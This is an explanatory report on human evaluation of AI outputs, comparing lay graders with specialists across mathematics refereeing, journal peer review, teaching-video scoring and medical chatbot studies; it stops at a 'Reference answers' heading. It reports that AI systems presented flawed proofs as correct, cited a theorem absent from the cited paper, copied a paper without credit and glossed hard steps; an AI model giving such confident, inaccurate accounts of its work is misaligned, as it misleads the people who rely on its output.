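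Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, argues that non-experts find it harder to judge texts as their quality approaches that of human writing. Reiter's main evidence is a study of "reflections", which are a therapist's restatements of what a client has said. Therapists and lay people rated reflections written by therapists and by two language models, GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3. The correlation between lay people's and therapists' ratings was 0.74 for GPT-2 but 0.44 for GPT-3. Reiter suggests that GPT-3's problems were subtler, or that its fluency misled the lay people.

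Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 produced fewer terrible reflections. Its outputs would then have differed less in quality, which by itself lowers a correlation. Suppose a lay rating is the therapist's rating plus random noise. If the noise stays the same, the correlation falls from 0.74 to 0.44 when the standard deviation of quality shrinks by about 55%.

If the correlation fell because the spread shrank, averaging about five times as many lay ratings would bring it back to 0.74, since the noise would cancel out. If it fell because lay people lack knowledge that therapists have, extra lay ratings would help much less.

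The study also found that people judged the real therapists' reflections more harshly when they appeared alongside GPT-3's than when the same reflections appeared alongside GPT-2's. The effect was considerably stronger among lay people. If all graders see the same mix of texts, adding more of them won't remove this shift, because they share it.

Reiter's claim also depends on the subject. In a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts, Reiter and colleagues saw no large difference between lay people and experts. The translations in *Beyond Prompts* were mostly good enough to publish, yet assessors without translation training found 39% of an expert's marks when they compared two versions.

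The claim is most plausible where better models make fewer slips but still make mistakes that take knowledge to notice. Suppose an older model makes 80 effort-limited and 20 knowledge-limited errors, and a newer one makes 10 and 15. If the same three ordinary graders escalate any passage that at least one of them flags, they would find about 75% of the older model's errors but only 42% of the newer one's. Thirty such graders would find only about three-quarters of the newer model's errors, and if each had a 3% false-alarm rate, together they would flag 60% of the correct passages.

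## What do specialists catch, and what do they still miss?

Some of the clearest examples of errors that only specialists found come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the first ten problems with an internal model and thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company changed its mind after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

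The staff who first accepted the proof presumably knew far more mathematics than an ordinary grader, but they may not have been specialists in its field. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, noted that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many on the team, and OpenAI still rated both proofs as likely correct. But OpenAI didn't say what was wrong with the proof for problem 2, so its staff could have overlooked a mistake they knew enough to recognise.

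The Sociable reported that public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro confidently gave the First Proof team proofs for all ten problems, but experts who read them found only two correct.

### What the First Proof referees found

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal test, in which 30 mathematicians graded 39 AI-written solutions to ten new problems. Two or three referees who knew the field read each solution, without knowing which system had written it. Three of the errors they found show how much the knowledge needed to catch an error can vary.

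| Problem | Error | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | The proof quotes a theorem that the cited paper doesn't contain | Opening the paper |
| Probability | The proof depends on an unproved claim that would settle an open conjecture | Knowing the conjecture |
| Equations with random noise | The proof applies a result everywhere, though it holds only almost everywhere | Knowing exactly what the result says |

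Someone with modest mathematical training could catch the invented theorem by looking it up. The error in the last row is much harder to see. The task was to determine whether an equation has at most one stable long-run distribution. The proof needed a certain property to hold from every starting point, but cited a result that guarantees it only for almost every starting point. Handling the remaining starting points was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues judged that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error, but no non-experts graded the same proofs, so nobody knows how many would have caught it.

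The referees also noticed that the AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that "standard arguments" were enough. An ordinary grader may mistake the detail for care, but a specialist knows which step is hard and can go straight to it.

Noticing missing credit also took knowledge. Several solutions to a geometry problem closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, down to its labels for points, and two of them didn't cite it at all. A reader who had never seen the paper would have had no reason to suspect the copying.

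Specialists can raise false alarms too. One referee questioned a step that turned out to follow immediately from a textbook formula.

AI systems have improved quickly since then. First Proof (2026) reported in October that the best system in its third batch solved nine of ten problems, two more than in the previous batch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven, but the reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. Referees who grade the strongest systems may therefore find fewer false proofs and spend more of their time on attribution and clarity.

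### Plausible analyses and familiar work

A program can run without an error message and produce a neat table from a scientific analysis that makes no sense. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, used Claude Opus 4.6 on a research computing network to repeat published studies, including a genomics study of how a bacterium copes with stress. Claude wrote 27 scripts and completed a ten-stage analysis, but a biologist had to correct it along the way. Claude had run some analyses on reduced datasets that could give only meaningless results, put genes in the wrong functional categories, and chosen unsuitable statistical tests.

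Thareja and colleagues think people without this expertise would probably have accepted several of the errors as valid. A statistician from another field might have caught the unsuitable tests, but it took a biologist to catch the problem with the gene categories. One team member, Berent Aldikacti, was also the first author of the original genomics study, which gave the team an unusual advantage. The team's study doesn't give a detection rate for the biologist, since nobody planted errors or counted the ones that got through.

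Epoch AI's staff know the tasks they grade even better, because the tasks come from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the staff gave models regular work, such as graphic design and research planning, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

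In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. An outsider could easily miss both faults, because noticing them requires some knowledge of what has already been done in the field and what matters in it. But the gap between the two models doesn't by itself show the value of specialist graders, because Epoch AI's tasks differ from ordinary benchmark questions and GPT-6.2 Astra may just be worse at them.

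### Planted errors in journal articles

These cases show that specialists catch errors other people would probably miss, but not what share of errors specialists catch. Some of the best evidence on that share comes from medical journals, where researchers have sent reviewers papers with planted errors.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper accepted by the BMJ, a leading medical journal, and introduced eight weaknesses into it. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a review. On average, they commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. Neither hiding who wrote the paper nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

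*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer was due to receive three papers over several months, each with nine major errors and five minor ones.

| Paper | Major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| First, before any training | 9 | 2.6 |
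| Second | 9 | 2.7 |
| Third | 9 | 3.0 |

*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, a 2004 study by the same team, compared three groups of reviewers. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a workshop, another worked through a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. The trained groups found about three major errors in the second paper, while the untrained group found 2.1. The advantage had disappeared by the third paper, about six months later.

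Reviewers probably missed some errors for lack of effort rather than knowledge. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which medical researchers learn to look for. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection did. The gain from training was also temporary, which suggests that training reminded reviewers what to check more than it gave them lasting new knowledge.

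The counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two good reasons to reject a paper may not bother to write down a third. A grader who must mark every error has more reason to keep going, so these rates may not apply directly to AI outputs. Still, a project shouldn't assume that one specialist will find most of the serious errors in a long report.

### Knowing a fact and missing the error

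People sometimes fail to notice a falsehood even though they know enough to reject it. Psychologists call this knowledge neglect. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From words to meaning*, found that most people answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether experts avoid such mistakes in their own field. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both subjects and looked out for errors as they went. Some questions contained a false assumption. One asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold.

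This design resembles the earlier suggestion of having doctors and tax lawyers grade each other's material. The students missed fewer errors in their own subject, but they still missed some even when the false words were bold and underlined, so they probably hadn't just skipped over them. Cantor and Marsh suggest that people often judge whether a statement seems right instead of retrieving the relevant fact from memory.

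The same thing could happen with the answer about shingles. A doctor may know that Shingrix has replaced Zostavax and still read past "Zostavax", because it is a shingles vaccine and the sentence is about vaccination. Language models probably make many errors of this kind, since their wrong words tend to fit the context.

For that doctor, the outdated vaccine is an effort-limited error, but a longer deadline may help less than asking "Which vaccine would you recommend?" before showing the AI's answer. Having recalled the current vaccine, the doctor should more easily notice that the AI's advice conflicts with it. Cantor and Marsh's participants were students answering short questions, so the method would need testing with practising specialists and full-length answers.

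### Checking someone else's grade

Specialists increasingly check grades that a model has already given. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people do this, using an AI grader of the same name that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts, all with a university degree and teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations and rated how much they agreed with each one.

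The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points off on a five-point scale. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors. The experts disagreed with the wrong score 44% of the time, and with 10% of the scores that were about right. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores two points off to 55% for scores four points off.

Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that took knowledge from outside the video to recognise, and the experts had just watched and scored the same videos, so lack of subject knowledge can't explain most of the misses. Some misses may have been differences of opinion, however, because the experts' first scores agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38).

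The AI grader also caught a factual error that all 12 experts had missed. A biology video placed DNA replication in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before this division begins. The experts were specialists in teaching, which gave them no advantage over ordinary graders on this error. One commented that they didn't have the knowledge to judge the point.

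Knowing who gave a grade can affect how specialists correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was labelled as coming from a person or an AI, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. They then measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating.

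When the score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label than under the human label. A gap of 10 points under the human label, for example, would be about 12 under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect for harsh scores to experts' belief that the AI had greater ability and responsibility.

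The label contained no information about the student's work, and random assignment made the groups of experts who saw each label similar. The extra gap therefore came from how the experts used their knowledge, not from how much they had. A simple precaution is to have specialists record their own grade before they see anyone else's.

### A second specialist for the same output

Because specialists are expensive, projects often give each output to only one. A second specialist can catch some errors that the first missed. As with ordinary graders, the second adds less if both tend to miss the same errors.

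On average, each reviewer in Schroter and colleagues' experiment found 29% of the nine major errors in the first paper. If the errors were all equally hard to find and reviewers missed them independently, two reviewers would together find 49%. If instead each reviewer had a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of the other six, one reviewer would still find 29% on average, but two would together find only 44% and three would find 54%.

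A second specialist also adds false alarms. At the rates in *EduPanel*, two specialists whose mistakes were independent would catch 69% of the wrong scores if the project acted on an objection from either of them, but they would also object to 19% of the correct ones. The project can reduce these false alarms by having both specialists grade separately and then discuss each other's objections, because one can point out a textbook formula that the other had forgotten.

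*ProofLoom* (2026) describes a way to grade formal mathematics using less expert time. A human expert and an AI reviewer each gave a score from 1 to 7, and a second expert stepped in only when the scores differed. But if the first expert and the AI both miss an error and give the same score, the second expert never sees it.

### When the specialty is too narrow

A second specialist with the same training may not help if the error lies outside their shared field. All 12 *EduPanel* experts missed the error about DNA replication. A thirteenth teacher might well have missed it too, so a cell biologist would have been more useful.

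Some outputs draw on several kinds of knowledge. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the three mathematicians who contributed the First Proof problem about equations with random noise, said that solving it had required the right mix of people, since some had the main idea and others knew how to prove the estimates it needed. Two referees with different knowledge would probably also catch more errors in such a proof than two with the same background.

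Someone from a neighbouring field can also mistake a convention of the field for an error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives an example from the first batch of First Proof problems. Mathematicians who work on the topic of problem 7 normally assume that certain groups are "linear", although this isn't true in general. One AI-written proof left this assumption unstated and also contained a well-hidden fatal error. An AI checker without guidance was likely to object to the unstated assumption and miss the fatal error. A mathematician from another field could do the same. A second specialist who works on this topic could dismiss the objection and might find the fatal error.

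In very small fields, a qualified referee can be hard to find. First Proof asked the problem contributors to suggest referees, which is sensible because they know who is qualified. But close colleagues may have learned the same methods and miss the same errors.

### When specialists disagree

Sometimes two specialists give different grades because one of them missed something, which a discussion can settle. In other cases, they have seen the same fault but disagree about how serious it is.

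One First Proof solution, for instance, relied on a supposedly known fact that doesn't appear in the literature. The referees agreed about the gap and thought the fact was probably true, but debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. Clearer definitions of the grades can reduce such disagreement. The editors separated minor from major revisions by asking referees whether they would trust another mathematician in the field to fix the problem without a further check. Recording the error separately from the overall grade also helps, since it shows that the referees agreed about the mathematics.

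Experts also disagree about substance. *HERA* (2026) tested an AI agent that measures quantum devices, and had two experts grade 212 items drawn from the agent's claims. Both experts graded 145 of the items, and their grades matched exactly on 65% of those. On nine items, one expert judged the claim correct and the other judged it wrong. Agreement fell to 57% for claims that drew inferences from the measurements. When the second expert gave a lower grade than the first and left a note, the note was a caveat about the physics.

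The two experts disagreed even about which claims could be checked. The first called 24 claims unverifiable and the second called 51, but only eight were on both lists. If they had chosen at random, about six would have been. The first expert had graded 32 of the second expert's 51 as correct. A project with only the first expert would have counted those 32 claims as successes, even though another qualified person considered them unverifiable.

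In a case like this, the second specialist shows how uncertain the grade is but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A third could break the tie, but the question would still be unsettled. *RMA* (2026) had at least three mathematicians grade AI solutions to each First Proof problem. For the first batch, it recorded a solution as correct or incorrect only if all the experts agreed, and as inconclusive otherwise.

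*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second batch of referee reports into a test for AI graders, keeping only solutions on which the referees agreed. This gives a cleaner answer key, but a grader could do well on the test and still struggle with the proofs the specialists disagreed about.

Specialists can agree more without having resolved their differences. After the *EduPanel* experts saw the AI's scores, their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Their scores also moved closer to the reference scores, but the researcher who set those had considered the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller when measured against averages of the experts' original scores. Nobody rescored the videos without the AI's help, so part of the change may have come from practice. The experts' scores may also have converged because they had all read the same opinion.

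## Which parts of a medical answer can lay people rate?

Someone without medical training can't tell whether the dose in the shingles answer is right, but can report whether the instructions were clear. Many studies therefore have clinicians rate the medical content and lay people rate how the answer reads and whether it would help them. This saves clinicians' time and collects opinions that clinicians may not be able to supply. But some questions that usually go to lay people, such as whether an answer is trustworthy, depend partly on medical facts.

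### An early split: Med-PaLM

Google developed the medical language model Med-PaLM by adapting a general model, Flan-PaLM, with 65 example answers from clinicians. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) compared both models' answers with clinicians' answers to the same 140 questions. These were typical consumer questions, such as how serious atrial fibrillation is.

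Nine other clinicians, from the US, the UK and India, rated the answers without knowing their source. Five lay people in India judged whether each answer addressed the question's intent and was helpful. Only one clinician and one lay person rated each answer.

| Share of answers that... | Rater | Clinicians' answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with scientific consensus | Clinician | 92.9% | 61.9% | 92.6% |
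| Contain wrong or inappropriate content | Clinician | 1.4% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| Omit important information | Clinician | 11.1% | 47.6% | 15.3% |
| Could lead to harm | Clinician | 5.7% | 29.7% | 5.9% |
| Are wrong or unsuitable for some group of patients ("bias") | Clinician | 1.4% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Address the question's intent | Lay person | 95.9% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| Are helpful | Lay person | 91.1% | 60.6% | 80.3% |

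The lay ratings put the three sources in the same order as the clinicians' ratings of consensus, omissions and harm. But the medical examples raised lay ratings of helpfulness by 20 percentage points without reducing the share of answers with wrong content, which went from 16.1% to 18.7% (a difference that could easily be chance). A company with only the lay ratings would have seen a large improvement, but wouldn't have known that almost a fifth of the answers still contained something wrong.

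Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned from the examples to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for errors. If so, the lay raters may have rewarded the extra detail without being able to check it.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were rough even then. The harm rates for Med-PaLM and the clinicians correspond to about eight answers each, so the true rates could differ by several points even though the measured rates are nearly the same. Each answer also had only one rater, so we can't tell whether an answer was rated harmful because it was harmful or because the rater was strict.

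### Three newer chatbots

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used a similar split in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They had three chatbots answer the same 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Average rating | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
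|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

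Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians' ratings distinguished between the models and the lay people's hardly did. This fits the trust ratings well, where the best and worst models were only 0.15 points apart, compared with 0.54 for the physicians' accuracy ratings and 1.21 for their completeness ratings. It fits the lay ratings of actionability less well, where the gap was 0.71 points and the models ranked in the same order as they did for accuracy. The lay ratings for ease of understanding put the models in the opposite order.

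The two groups also answered different questions. Nobody asked the lay people whether the answers were accurate, so the study can't show that they would have been unable to judge accuracy. Their instructions explained trustworthiness with the question "Does it sound reliable and believable?", and all three chatbots sound reliable.

The study also compared lay trust with physicians' accuracy ratings answer by answer. The correlation was moderate for Gemini (0.47) but very weak for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03). Noise may partly explain the low correlations. Each group's average ratings had a reliability of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean no noise, so even a perfect link between trust and accuracy would produce a correlation of only about 0.5. Thirty answers per model are also too few to establish how closely lay trust follows accuracy.

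The lay group was small and unusual too. Nine of its ten members lived in Europe, half were studying for a bachelor's degree, and the average age was about 25. Older patients might find different answers easy to understand.

### When lay people judge accuracy

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in NEJM AI) came closer to asking lay people about accuracy. The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy.

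The study had 300 participants in three experiments. In one experiment, people judged whether each answer was valid and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5, without knowing the source of the answers. The results cover 96 people, who saw ten answers each.

| Lay judgment | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
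| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The participants rated only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers "not valid", compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones and 19% of the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors' answers look hurried. For example, one about taping fingers to prevent injury misspells "circulation". The participants may have rated the answers on how well they were written because they couldn't assess the medical content.

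However, the result probably exaggerates how badly lay people did. The physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no", and three maybes and a yes were enough to class it as low accuracy. Some low-accuracy answers may have been vague instead of wrong.

The physicians who set these classes also seem to have known that the answers came from an AI. When three of them rated both the AI's answers and the doctors', they scored the AI's significantly lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. The two groups were different people, but the gap suggests that knowing the source made the first group harsher.

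GPT-3 is also several generations old, though lay people may find newer models' errors no easier to notice.

Patients with a chronic disease know more about it than most lay people, so they might be better at rating answers about it. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with inflammatory bowel disease. Three specialists and three patients compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions with those in a handbook written mostly by specialists. The specialists rated the handbook's answers as more accurate, and the patients rated the chatbot's as more accurate. This disagreement doesn't show in the average accuracy scores across all six people, which were 4.11 for the handbook and 4.12 for the chatbot.

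Yan and colleagues think the patients may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the chatbot's mistakes. This is plausible, but nobody counted the mistakes independently. The specialists may have preferred their colleagues' answers partly for their style, since two of the six raters said they could tell the two sets of answers apart. The evidence for the specialists' preference is fairly weak (p = 0.02). Yan and colleagues treated a similar result for empathy (p = 0.03) as inconclusive because they had run many tests.

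### When patients distrust sound answers

In a study of cancer patients, distrust was a bigger problem than excessive trust. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations between patients and oncologists in China and had GPT-4 reply to the patients' messages (*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*). Three oncologists checked both sets of replies for errors. Twenty people in treatment for cancer rated how trustworthy the replies were, with two rating each consultation.

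| | Oncologists' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanations of symptoms or test results** | | |
| Contain an error, according to the medical panel | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients | 77% | 78% |
| **Decisions about treatment** | | |
| Contain an error, according to the medical panel | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients | 93% | 51% |

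For explanations, the chatbot made more errors, but patients trusted it as much as they trusted the oncologists. (Bai and colleagues report that the difference in errors is not significant, with p = 0.39, but a standard test on their counts of 117 and 180 errors gives p < 0.001.) For treatment decisions, error rates differed less, by about one percentage point, but trust differed by 42 points. Patients' trust is therefore a poor measure of how often the replies were wrong.

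Patients can notice when a reply ignores their situation, and these patients may have noticed this flaw where the accuracy scale did not capture it. Oncologists often knew the treatment history of the person who had written to them, while the chatbot had only the messages. If a patient in chemotherapy reports nausea, general advice about diet might be accurate and still be a poor reply.

Lay people are less likely to notice when a plausible explanation is wrong. One patient with a history of breast cancer had persistent back pain, and a chatbot attributed the pain to muscles or bones. A doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A worried reader could easily find the reply clear and reassuring.

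### Does any clinician count as an expert?

Clinicians differ from one another, though a split form often has one box for all of them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 questions that health professionals had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover, Germany. Three physicians with different amounts of experience compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT 3.5's and noted whether each answer contained factual errors.

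| Rater | Years of experience | Chatbot answers flagged | Centre's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced | 4 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert (clinical pharmacologist) | 23 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The expert flagged the most answers from both sources, but the middle rater flagged fewer of the chatbot's answers than the beginner did. There was only one rater at each level, so these differences could reflect how strict each person was. The study had no answer key, so a flag might be a real error, a false alarm or, as some of the raters' comments show, an omission. The three agreed poorly about which answers contained errors (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49).

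They agreed almost perfectly on which source was better, preferring the centre's answer on at least 68 of the 70 questions. But despite the blinding, they recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-written, which may have influenced them. Comparing two answers is also easier than finding everything wrong with one.

All three were physicians, so the study doesn't measure what lay people would catch. But some of the errors look easy to check. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, which anyone could refute with one search. It also recommended a blood-clotting test for patients on newer anticoagulants, although the test suits only an older type. A lay reader would have little reason to question that advice.

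### What lay people know best

Lay people have the final say on whether they understood an answer. If a patient can't follow the instructions, a clinician who finds them clear can't overrule the patient.

Patients also know what they wanted to find out. In Bai and colleagues' study, the oncologists rated 98% of the chatbot's replies about treatment decisions as fully complete, but the patients rated 35% as only slightly complete or worse. The two groups defined completeness differently. The oncologists checked whether any clinically important information was missing, while the patients checked whether the reply had addressed every question in the message. A reply could easily include all the clinically important information and still leave one of the questions unaddressed.

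Involving patients may also improve the answers themselves. Patients helped doctors write 20 of the answers in the bowel-disease handbook. These answers scored clearly higher than ChatGPT's, although the handbook and ChatGPT scored about the same overall. The patients contributed mainly on psychological issues, where their experience was probably most useful.

### How "helpful" can reward wrong content

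How helpful an answer is depends partly on whether it is true. Few people would call the shingles answer helpful if they knew the dose was three times too high. A lay rater who doesn't know this may give it top marks because it specifies the drug, the number of tablets and how often to take them. If the answer were harder to understand, the patient might ask a pharmacist, who could catch the error.

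Warm language can create the same problem. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. Training a model to maximise lay ratings could therefore make it more pleasant but less safe.

People who rate several qualities of an answer don't necessarily judge each one separately. In Yan and colleagues' study, ratings of the chatbot's accuracy and completeness correlated at 0.76, and ratings of its overall quality and empathy correlated at 0.84. This may be because answers that are good in one way are also good in others, but raters may also form one general impression and use it for every rating.

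More specific questions should help. A project could ask, "If everything in this answer is correct, does it tell you what you wanted to know?" instead of asking whether the answer is helpful. Lay people can answer that without judging the medicine. To check whether the answer is easy to understand, the project could have readers explain in their own words what they would do next, rather than asking them to rate its clarity. For the shingles answer, someone might reply, "Take two tablets three times a day." This would show that the instructions were clear, and a clinician who read it would notice the overdose.

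Averaging the ratings can hide a low accuracy score. An answer that gets 5 for clarity and 1 for accuracy averages 3, the same as an answer that gets 3 for both. It's safer to require minimum scores for accuracy and avoiding harm, then use the lay ratings to choose among the answers that pass.

### Can clinicians speak for patients?

Projects that already pay clinicians may want them to rate empathy and clarity too. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which six clinicians rated the empathy of replies to patients' messages, while 30 lay people rated only their satisfaction.

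Bai and colleagues had both groups rate empathy, and their ratings differed sharply. The table shows the share of replies rated in the top two of five categories.

| Type of message | Raters | Oncologists' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explanations | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Treatment decisions | Patients | 70% | 17% |

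The oncologists on the panel found the chatbot more empathetic for both kinds of message, but the patients found the real oncologists more empathetic. Bai and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's long replies, which included words of comfort and lifestyle advice, seemed caring to the medical panel but left patients unsure what mattered. In the bowel-disease study, patients also found the doctors' answers more empathetic, while the specialists saw no clear difference.

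Other studies suggest that patients and clinicians often agree. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of pooled results from several studies, found that raters, who included patients, clinicians and third parties, considered AI replies more empathetic by about one standard deviation, a large difference. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists. Users with more than ten years' experience of therapy rated one of the models, Llama, even more favourably. Long experience as a patient therefore doesn't always make people prefer human answers.

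Clinicians' empathy ratings may therefore be good enough for some purposes, but project leads can't assume so. They could ask patients and clinicians to rate the same 50 answers, and let clinicians continue alone only if the two groups rank the answers similarly.

Both groups should rate answers without knowing who or what wrote them. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, online participants rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

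There is less evidence on whether clinicians can judge how clear an answer is to patients. Clinicians know the vocabulary, so they may not notice which words patients don't know. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, lay people tended to find ChatGPT answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete (correlations of about −0.37). But the physicians didn't rate clarity, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the difficulty. Physicians can also disagree with each other about language. The three in Hannover agreed less about the quality of the language than they would have by chance (an alpha of −0.16), though those answers were for health professionals.

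Readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length, aren't a good substitute for readers either. Shekar and colleagues' participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', but a standard formula showed no significant difference. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, the chatbots' answers scored as harder to read than the physicians'. Neither a good readability score nor a feeling of understanding proves that a reader has understood, which is another reason to ask readers to explain the answer.

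### Who should rate each dimension

The table below gives a reasonable default. Clinicians can write criteria for other graders, as physicians did for OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench, or review only the answers that need their knowledge, so they don't have to grade every answer themselves.

| Dimension | Who should rate it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical consensus | Clinicians in the relevant field | Outdated advice can look as convincing as current advice |
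| Wrong content | Clinicians in the relevant field, with help from lay people who can search the web | Lay people can check what a drug is for, but may not suspect a wrong dose |
| Missing medical information | Clinicians in the relevant field | Nothing in the text shows what is missing |
| Unanswered questions | Patients or other lay people | They can compare the answer with what the patient asked |
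| Urgency | Clinicians | It depends on what the symptoms could mean |
| Potential harm | At least two clinicians | Doctors' estimates of harm often differ |
| Suitability for different groups of patients | Clinicians and members of those groups | Clinicians know the medical differences, and members know their own circumstances |
| Clarity | The intended readers, who explain the answer in their own words | Clinicians already know the terms, and readers can wrongly believe they have understood |
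| Actionability | The intended readers, then a clinician | Readers know whether they could follow the advice, but not whether they should |
| Empathy | Patients in a similar situation | Clinicians sometimes prefer the opposite reply |
| Helpfulness | Patients, after clinicians have approved the content | Wrong advice can seem helpful |
| Trustworthiness | Patients, but only to learn how people react | Trust is weak evidence of accuracy |

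## Can specialists' knowledge be passed to other graders?

Specialists don't have to grade every answer themselves if they can write down what other graders need to know. In the shingles example, a pharmacist can tell ordinary graders that the patient should take 1,000 mg once a day. The dose error is then effort-limited for those graders, because they only have to compare that dose with the answer's 1,000 mg three times a day.

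A specialist can pass on this knowledge in several forms.

| What the specialist supplies | Example | What the grader then does |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A correct answer to the same question | Compares the two answers |
| Rubric | "Recommends 1,000 mg of valaciclovir once a day" | Decides whether the answer meets each criterion |
| Source | The dosing table from the drug's label | Finds the right row and applies it |
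| Critique | "This dose is for people with healthy kidneys" | Checks whether the objection is right |

Reference answers and rubrics save money only if several outputs need the same knowledge. Suppose a pharmacist at $90 an hour takes 30 minutes to write criteria for a question, or 10 minutes to grade one answer directly. An ordinary grader at $12 an hour applies the criteria in five minutes. Using the criteria costs $45 plus $1 per answer, while direct grading costs $15 per answer, so the criteria are cheaper from the fourth answer on. Written criteria therefore suit a benchmark, where many models answer the same questions, better than a live service where every patient asks something different.

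### Reference answers

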